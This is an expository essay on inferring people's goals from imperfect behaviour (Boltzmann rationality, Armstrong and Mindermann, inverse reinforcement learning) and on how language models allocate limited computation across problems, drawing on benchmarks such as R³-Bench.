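Watching her for longer doesn't correct the mistake. If she takes the 5 a second time, the observer who assumes full planning puts the chance that she values the path at about 1 in 22,000. Allowing for more random error in her choices only delays the wrong conclusion. With β = 0.1, one choice lowers the probability to 38 percent, but ten such choices bring it back down to 0.7 percent. This happens because the model treats her errors as independent, while someone who plans only a short way ahead makes the same error every time.

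The observer does better if he is unsure how far she plans. Suppose he considers full planning and two-step planning equally likely. After she takes the 5, the probability that she values the path is 33 percent, and the probability that she plans only two steps ahead is 67 percent. If she later meets the same payoff two steps away, where her limit doesn't matter, and goes for it, he can be 98 percent sure that she values it and plans only two steps ahead.

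### Why behaviour is not enough by itself

That inference worked because the observer considered only two goals and two planning depths, and assumed that she was trying to get what she valued. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such assumptions, an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behaviour, even by favouring simpler explanations.

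They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, any reward function whatever fits her behaviour if he pairs it with a suitable planner. For example, he could explain everything she does in these ways:

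- She wants nothing and would behave like this whatever her goals were.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants the opposite, and always chooses what is worst for her.

All of these explanations predict the same behaviour, so Friedman's test of predictive accuracy can't distinguish between them. But a machine designed to help her should act very differently depending on which one is true.

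Occam's razor doesn't rule out absurd explanations of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest explanation of her behaviour takes 100,000 bits. A program can run that explanation to find out what she does, then use a few more lines to define a planner that does the same regardless of the reward. This absurd explanation is barely longer than the simplest one. Similarly, adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation reverses both her goals and her planning. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

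Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation has to state how large each effect is and which part of the behaviour counts as a mistake. The claim about length is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

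The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational model is a strong one. A weaker one is that the person has some biases from a short list, such as planning only a few steps ahead. The observer then estimates these biases together with the person's goals. The observer can also assume that people's planning is close to Boltzmann-rational and learn the details from cases where their goals are known. People often agree about what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

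Looking inside the agent may also help reveal its goals. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She can lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she based her call on the cards or on Bob's confidence, provided they knew what the symbols in it stood for.

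Simon wanted to study how people decide because he thought it would improve predictions. To infer a person's goals, we need to know how they decide even when our predictions of their behaviour are already perfect. This supports Simon's case more strongly than any prediction error does.

### When a wrong model still finds the right goal

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate identified the harmless errors for an observer with unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to imply the same best behaviour as the true one. The stronger standard also requires it to rank all other behaviours in the same order.

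By the less demanding standard, the Boltzmann-rational model correctly identifies the best behaviour as long as, in each situation, the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best action most often. Her errors don't have to follow the exponential formula. By contrast, a model that assumes she always acts optimally tolerates no errors.

Inferring how a person ranks every option, including gambles, is much harder than identifying her best option. The Boltzmann-rational model succeeds at this only if she is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer may have the wrong value of β. Suppose she has three options worth 10, 1 and 0, and chooses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time because of how they rank, regardless of how far apart their values are. An observer using the model with β = 1 would infer that the middle option is 0.7 below the best and the worst is 1.8 below it. The observer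 would have identified the best option but not how much better it is. If she were offered the middle option or a coin toss between the other two, she would want the toss, which is worth 5 on average. A machine relying on the model would choose the middle option for her, because it would value the toss at 0.9 below the best option.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for occasional mistakes but assumes that a person takes the best action more often than any other. This isn't true of someone who can't see three steps ahead, so the model handles slips of the hand much better than limits on planning.

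Skalse and Abate found that the standard models also need the right discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait. Suppose a reward loses 30 percent of its value to her per step, so that a payoff of 10 three steps away is worth 3.4 to her now. She sensibly takes an immediate 5 instead. An observer who assumes a loss of only 10 percent per step will conclude that the payoff would be worth less than 6.9 to her if she got it immediately. He might then give her 8 instead of the payoff when both are available immediately, although she would prefer the 10. In practice, researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. The theorem requires an exact match, so it doesn't establish how large the error is when the assumed rate is nearly right.

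### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much wrong models of people damage inferences about their goals, using simulations in which the true goals were known. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, optimism, loss aversion and planning only a few steps ahead, in 20 small environments. An observer watched up to 30 steps and then calculated the probability of each of 64 possible goals.

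Treating these people as Boltzmann-rational often gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original probabilities. The hidden path example shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability he gave to the truth. If he ignores a two-step planner's behaviour, he gives the truth 50 percent and his penalty is 0.69. If he watches her and assumes she is a full planner, he gives the truth a high probability when the path is worth nothing to her and a very low one when it is worth 10, so his average penalty is about 2.5.

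Surprisingly, people's errors can help an observer who understands them. Suppose the path is worth either 10 or 6 to her and she can see all of it. An optimizer takes the path over the 5 either way, so the observer learns nothing about which value is correct. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 sometimes takes the 5, and does so 40 times as often if the path is worth 6 as if it is worth 10. Her errors therefore indicate how strongly she prefers the path. In the simulations, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would, if it was present to the right degree and the observer modelled it correctly.

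Chan and colleagues found the same in a simulated driving task with four possible goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way regardless of her goal, so the observer could only assign each goal a probability of 25 percent. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the observer could typically assign her true goal a probability of about 50 percent.

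To benefit from this, the observer needs a precise model of the person's errors, and a wrong model can be harmful. Suppose the path is worth either 6 or 20, and he wrongly believes the person sees only half of any distant payoff. When she takes the path, he puts the probability that it is worth 20 at 89 percent, when it should be 58 percent. On average, he would do better not to watch her. In the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength beat the Boltzmann-rational model in many cases but not all. An earlier attempt to learn biases from data, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, improved only slightly on assuming Boltzmann rationality. They attributed this to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method.

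Simulated people also have only the biases that researchers give them. Nobody has an independent record of real people's true goals to compare with the inferred ones.

### Estimating how far someone plans

An observer can estimate a person's planning limit from her behaviour instead of assuming it. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of computation a person does before acting as an unknown number, like β. They choose a search method the person might be using and calculate how likely her actions would be if she stopped after one step, two steps and so on. They then look for the goals and stopping points that make her actual behaviour most likely. This takes little more computation than a single full search, because a 20-step search includes all the shorter ones.

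The first test of the method used programs searching for the best of five exits from a maze. The programs looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and each exit had its own reward, which the method had to infer. It recovered the five planning depths almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44 percent of the programs' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann-rational model. The Boltzmann-rational model estimated about the same β for all five programs, so β did not distinguish a program that looked one step ahead from one that looked twenty.

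This was an easy test, because the programs used exactly the search method that the model assumed. The model still got more than half of the moves wrong, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to mistakes about the rewards. Knowing how far an agent plans may therefore not be enough to infer its goals.

With real people, the gain in accuracy nearly disappeared. One dataset came from 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the players by skill, their model identified the intended colour 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a model with a Boltzmann parameter. When they grouped the games by difficulty, their model scored 82.7 percent and the Boltzmann model 83.5. A model based only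 on the literal meaning of each description scored 83.3 percent.

They also predicted human chess moves. A model that estimated how long players searched was about 44.2 percent accurate, compared with 43.6 to 43.8 percent for a model that estimated how far players departed from their first instinct. The goal in chess is known, so this tested predicting moves, not inferring goals.

These results are a good argument for keeping the simpler model if prediction is all that matters, but the estimated limits are still informative. In chess, the estimated searches were longer for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for slower games. In the colour game, the estimates suggest that the weakest speakers were speaking literally, while better ones sometimes took the listener into account. The Boltzmann parameter showed no such clear pattern in that game. A teacher who wanted to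 know why a speaker was misunderstood would learn more from the model with limits, even though both models infer the intended colour about equally well.

### What language models expect of people

A language model also has to infer people's goals from what they write and do. Nobody gives it a formula for how goals lead to actions, so its assumptions about people come from its training. Researchers can find out what those assumptions are by asking it to predict people's choices.

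*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. In that theory, a person values a gamble at its average payoff, so a one in ten chance of $100 is worth $10. The models made the same error whether they were predicting a person's choice or playing a person.

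Liu and colleagues also compared the inferences that the models and people drew from the same decisions by others. The two correlated highly, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. People asked to check a model's conclusions about someone's goals may therefore miss errors caused by this assumption, since they are likely to make the same errors. A better check is whether the model can predict what the person does next.

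Later studies found that the errors don't always go in the same direction. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini predict participants' choices in lottery games from their age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people made, though o1-mini, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, came closer. Someone who maximizes expected value is indifferent to risk, so overestimating people's rationality would not by itself explain these errors.

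*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated published experiments on business decisions with language models in place of the participants. The models usually reproduced the direction of people's biases but on average came closer to the optimal decision. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand from past sales. When demand was stable, they should have ignored the latest change, but people adjusted their forecasts by 59 percent of their last error. When demand was unstable, they should have adjusted by 94 percent, and people adjusted by 89 percent. The models adjusted less than people in both cases, which made them more rational than people when demand was stable and less rational when it was unstable.

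*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) comes closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It tested whether a model could learn a person's preferences from her past choices well enough to advise her. The models learned risk aversion reasonably well but consistently failed to learn disappointment aversion, an extra dislike of results that fall short of expectations. A model that misses this could recommend investments that suit a client's general caution but not her disappointment aversion.

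Much of the evidence on newer models concerns their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99.2 percent of gambles that were worth more on average than a sure alternative and 2.6 percent of those that were worth less. The older GPT-4o-mini accepted 83 percent of the better gambles and 54 percent of the worse ones. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) fitted a version of β to the gambles of four OpenAI models and found that it rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and that the newer models chose more consistently than people.

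Language models that maximize expected value are poor stand-ins for people in an experiment if researchers simply ask them to choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also advises caution about using language models to simulate people. But such a model might still correctly predict that people don't maximize expected value, so its own choices between gambles can't show how well it predicts theirs. More advanced models also don't choose more rationally in every task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer.

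## Language models working under a budget

A language model works through a problem by writing, so anyone who runs it can measure and limit how much computation it uses. Researchers can give the same agent the same problems with different budgets and see what changes. An optimizer would use a limited budget where it helps most, while a satisficer would work on each problem until it had an acceptable answer. Computer scientists have proposed a third kind of agent, which runs the best program its machine can run.

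### The best program for a machine

By the standard definition, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value at every moment. No chess computer can do this. A program that searched every line to the end would find the right move but run out of time long before playing it. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. An agent has bounded optimality if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment:

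l* = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

Here M is the machine, E is the set of situations it may face, and V is the average value of the outcome when M runs the program in those situations. V reflects the time spent computing, because the chess clock runs while the program computes.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold so many different programs that their number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them would get the best average score against a given group of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, but nobody knows which one.

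Choosing the best program instead of the best action answers the regress of deciding how much to decide, because an agent that already has the program only has to run it. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good had proposed maximizing the value of each decision after subtracting the value lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian object, as Simon did, that this often makes the problem harder. A program's designer does the work once, and every later decision benefits. Designers have limited time too, so they may never find the best program, but the agent does not have to look for it in the time it has to decide.

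Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for some simple machines. Their example is a mail sorter that can read addresses in several ways. If each second spent reading reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program always uses the procedure with the highest value after that reduction. Suppose one procedure reads 80 percent of addresses correctly and takes one second, while another reads 95 percent correctly and takes four seconds. If a correct reading is worth 1 and each second subtracts 0.1, the quick procedure is worth 0.70 and the slow one 0.55. The best program therefore always uses the quick procedure, and it can do so without calculating these values itself.

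The best program may also be a satisficer, because bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs and satisficing is one way for a program to work. For the book seller in the earlier example, the best program could be "take the first offer of at least $8.32".

### When to keep computing

Some programs adjust their effort as they go, so they need a way to tell when to stop. The value of a computation is the expected gain in the choice minus the cost of computing:

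value of computation = E[value of the choice made afterwards] − value of the choice made now − cost

Suppose an agent can take $5 for certain or an option that is equally likely to be worth $8 or nothing. Without further calculation, it should take the $5. Calculating the option's value first would let it take the $8 half the time and the $5 otherwise, for an average of $6.50. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $1.50. If the option could never be worth more than $4, the calculation could not change the choice, so it would not be worth doing at any cost.

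Psychologists apply the same idea to people. Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, is the best use of limited computation. It is a form of optimization that weighs the gain from a better choice against the thinking needed to make it.

When several problems share a budget, the cost of working on one is what the same effort would have achieved on the others. Suppose an agent has 12 units of effort for three problems, and t units solve a problem with probability

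1 − exp(−t/h)

where h is 2 for the easiest problem, 4 for the middle one and 40 for the hardest. Extra effort raises this probability at a rate of (1/h)exp(−t/h) per unit. In the best allocation, every problem that gets any effort must have the same rate, or the agent could gain by moving effort from one to another. With 4.9 units on the easiest problem and 7.1 on the middle one, both rates are about 0.043. The hardest problem starts at only 1/40, or 0.025, so it should get nothing.

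A satisficer might instead work on each problem until its chance of success reaches 90 percent, and then move on to the next. The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Effort on the easiest, middle and hardest problems | Problems solved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 1.59 |
| Optimum | 4.9, 7.1, 0 | 1.74 |
| Satisficer who starts with the easiest | 4.6, 7.4, 0 | 1.74 |
| Satisficer who starts with the hardest | 0, 0, 12 | 0.26 |

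The satisficer who starts with the easiest problem does almost as well as the optimizer. But the hardest problem would take 92 units to reach 90 percent, so a satisficer who starts there never gets to the others. One who takes the problems in random order solves 0.99 problems on average, much less than an equal split of the budget would.

### Six problems and one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task of this kind. They took 300 problems each from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning, and arranged them into contests of six problems: three easy, two medium and one hard. They judged difficulty by how much three reference models wrote when solving each problem. The models being tested did not see the difficulty labels, and scored one point for each correct answer.

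Eight models took part, and the main results cover six of them: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model's budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what it used on a contest when it had no limit. When a model had no tools, the budget limited the number of tokens, or word fragments, it could write. When it had tools, the budget limited the number of commands that did computation, such as running a program, but not how much the model could write.

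To find out what a better allocation could have achieved, Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of five budgets. They then looked for the division of the contest budget that would have solved the most problems, given those success rates. Averaging their results over the six models and three subjects gives:

| Setting | Budget | Problems solved in the contest | With the best allocation |
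|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20% | 1.72 | 2.93 |
| Without tools | 80% | 2.97 | 4.07 |
| With tools | 20% | 3.09 | 4.14 |
| With tools | 80% | 3.98 | 5.04 |

The best allocation beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget, and tied in the other. Longer prompts do not seem to explain much of the gap, because when two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average.

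The size of the gap is less certain, because choosing the best allocation in hindsight inflates its score. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem at each of the five budgets. With only five runs at each, the highest of the five observed success rates would average 75 percent. The published figures also don't quite match the stated method. The smallest budget for a single problem was 5 percent of the model's unlimited use, so a contest budget of 20 percent could cover at most four problems. Yet in three cases without tools, the reported average for the best allocation is above four.

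Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget. At the larger budget without tools, the equal split did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. (The abstract lists the number of models beaten as three, but the results section names these four.) The equal-split score came from 25 separate runs rather than a fresh run with six equal budgets, and a problem counted as solved if any of the 25 had solved it using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. A problem that each run had a 10 percent chance of solving within that limit would therefore be counted as solved 93 percent of the time. This makes the comparison weak evidence that models would do better by dividing their budgets equally.

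At the smaller budget, an equal split can leave too few tokens to solve the problems. GPT-5.5 would have had six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem. Its budget was so small because Wang and colleagues had switched off its extended reasoning. They did the same for Claude Opus 4.8, so the results may not apply to the versions of these models that reason at length.

The effect of problem order is better evidence of poor allocation. Wang and colleagues put the problems in random order, so a model that could pick out the promising ones should have done about as well on the last as on the first. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. At the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of a model's output, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 16.7 percent. This resembles the behaviour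 of the satisficer who takes problems in the order they come.

But the models did not always behave like satisficers, which stop once they have an acceptable answer. With tools and the larger budget, they often started a problem and then gave up without submitting anything. Giving up was the main reason for 67 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's classified misses, and 55 percent of GPT-5.5's, on problems that would have received part of the budget under the best allocation.

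Ten people divided the 18,000 records of the models at work among themselves and read them all. Five of the six models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed its strategy in more than half of the contests in a way that took account of new evidence and the remaining budget. With tools, four models made a substantial change of strategy in 38.5 to 63.4 percent of contests, and Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures may be too low for models that show little of their reasoning, because the readers counted only changes they could see. Only one person read each record, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed.

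DeepSeek-Chat, another model in the study, had ten commands for six problems in one programming contest. It used all ten writing and repairing a program for one easy problem, and the program was still wrong. In separate runs, it had solved four of the other problems with two commands each. Each repair may have looked worthwhile by itself, but the model never compared repairing the program with starting another problem.

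Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule: the model had to run one command on every problem before running a second on any. In programming, with the smaller budget, the rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. The models and the budget stayed the same, so if those gains are real, none of the three was running the best program available to it.

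In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rule lowered the score in four of six cases. Wang and colleagues think it helped in programming because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to help. Budget size may also explain the difference, since these models had seven or eight commands for a programming contest but only two or three in the other subjects, too few to try all six problems.

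### Longer reasoning on a single problem

Models seem to adapt better when they have only one problem to solve. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) showed four models a set of on/off variables and a record of trials, including the output of each trial. The models knew the logical rule and had to work out which two variables determined the output. Three variables give three possible pairs, and 16 give 120.

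A model can test the pairs one at a time, or it can use each trial to cross off the pairs that the trial rules out. Suppose eight of 16 variables are on in a trial, and the output is positive. If the rule requires both variables to be on, only 28 of the 120 pairs remain. If it requires exactly one of them to be on, 64 remain. Crossing off pairs is therefore more useful when the rule requires both variables to be on.

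The models' behaviour broadly followed this logic. They mostly tested pairs one at a time when there were few variables, and crossed off pairs more often as the number of variables grew. They crossed off pairs less often under the "exactly one" rule, and the Qwen models hardly did it at all. Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 examples. DeepSeek R1, the model whose output the study measured in most detail, also wrote more when there were more variables or trials.

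Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation. The change of strategy is some evidence for that. The longer answers are not, because a program that always tested every pair would also write more when there were more pairs, without comparing costs and benefits. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the length might reflect how well the models can keep track of intermediate results. The models had no other use for their tokens, so the experiment could not show whether they would stop when the tokens would be more useful elsewhere.

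Extra reasoning usually becomes less valuable as it goes on. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measures how far models fall short of a perfectly rational answer. On school mathematics problems, Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, had a shortfall of 86 percent with no reasoning, 15 percent with 256 tokens of reasoning and 12 percent with 2,048. The last 1,792 tokens reduced the shortfall by only 3 percentage points, so if another problem is waiting, most of them would probably be more useful there.

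Taking a model's most common answer over repeated attempts also helped. On a harder set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of answers from two to 32 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's shortfall from 45 to 21 percent. Longer reasoning helped the small models much less on recent competition problems, where even GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a shortfall of 43 percent.

On problems with checkable answers, the shortfalls that Qian and He call irrationality are error rates. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, a wrong answer counts against a program only if the same machine could have run a better program. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they compare each model's results with what it achieved on the same problems alone.

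The three studies all show that more computation can produce better answers. Their findings on adaptation are also compatible. Hu and colleagues found that a model can adjust its method to the problem it is working on, but it can still neglect the next five. To allocate a budget well, it also has to estimate what its effort would achieve on problems it has barely looked at.

### Does more computing power make the optimizing model true?

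If the task stays the same, more computing power usually brings an agent's behaviour closer to the optimizer's. On a machine ten times as fast, the mail sorter's slow procedure would be worth 0.91 and its quick one 0.79, so the best program would use the slow one instead. On a fast enough machine, the time a procedure takes hardly matters, and the best procedure is the most accurate one. Someone predicting whether a language model will get a routine sum right may therefore do well to assume that it will.

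Some choices are impractical to compute because the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studied an agent that must choose the action with the highest expected payoff after receiving a signal about the state of the world. The agent knows exactly how the signal was produced. If certain problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can always find the best action, unless one action is best in every state.

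Accepting an approximate answer does not necessarily help. Suppose an investor can choose a safe asset that pays 6 or a risky one that pays 10 in good times and 2 in bad times. Always choosing the safe asset guarantees him at least 60 percent of the highest expected payoff. Liu proved, under the same kind of assumption, that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more after every signal.

The proof uses signals that depend on whether some combination of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true. With n values there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a thousand times as fast could try every combination for only about ten more values in the same time.

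This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary decisions may be much easier. Liu also shows that when there are not too many possible signals, an agent can simulate the process that produces them and, with high probability, choose well on average. More computing power can make those simulations more accurate. An optimizing model may therefore work well for many everyday choices even though it cannot be true of every choice.

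Competing tasks are a more practical obstacle. In the example with three problems, the hardest one becomes worth attempting once the budget exceeds about 15 units. But if the budget doubles to 24 and the number of problems also doubles, to two of each kind, the best plan is still to skip the hardest ones. Extra computing power removes the need to choose between tasks only if the amount of useful work grows more slowly than the budget.

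In Wang and colleagues' contests, quadrupling the budget did little to improve how language models allocated their effort. Without tools, their average score rose from 1.72 to 2.97, but the gap to the best allocation shrank only from 1.21 problems to 1.10. With tools, the gap stayed at about 1.1. More capable models did not clearly allocate better either, though that comparison covered only five models. Larger budgets therefore made the optimizing model better at predicting whether the language models would solve a problem, but hardly better at predicting how they would divide their effort.

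### Limited by its budget or designed to stop

A system can stop because it has run out of computation or because it has reached a target that its designer set. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that operating systems impose limits on a program from outside and do not represent the value of letting it continue. If a program stops because of such a limit, its behaviour is not evidence that the output met the program's criterion for a good enough result.

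Raising the budget can distinguish these cases. For example, three agents might face the three problems from the earlier example. The first wants to solve as many as possible and has no other use for its effort. The second starts with the easiest problem and works on each one until its chance of solving it reaches 90 percent. The third is an optimizer under costs that counts each unit of effort as a loss of 0.01 solved problems.

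| Agent | Budget of 12: effort used and problems solved | Budget of 200: effort used and problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer limited only by its budget | 12 units, 1.74 | 200 units, 2.98 |
| Satisficer with a 90 percent target | 12 units, 1.74 | 106 units, 2.70 |
| Optimizer that pays 0.01 per unit | 12 units, 1.74 | 57 units, 2.54 |

With a budget of 12 units, the three agents can't be told apart by their results. With 200, only the first uses its whole budget. Lowering the penalty on effort then distinguishes the other two. If it falls to 0.001 per unit, the optimizer that is penalized for effort increases its use from 57 units to 163, while the satisficer still stops at 106.

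Wang and colleagues recorded cases in which a model stopped before its budget forced it to. In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had noted that its answer to a puzzle broke one of the rules. It had a command left and considered returning to the puzzle, but submitted the same answer. An optimizer with no other use for the command would have tried again, and a satisficer would have stopped only if its target allowed an answer it knew was wrong.
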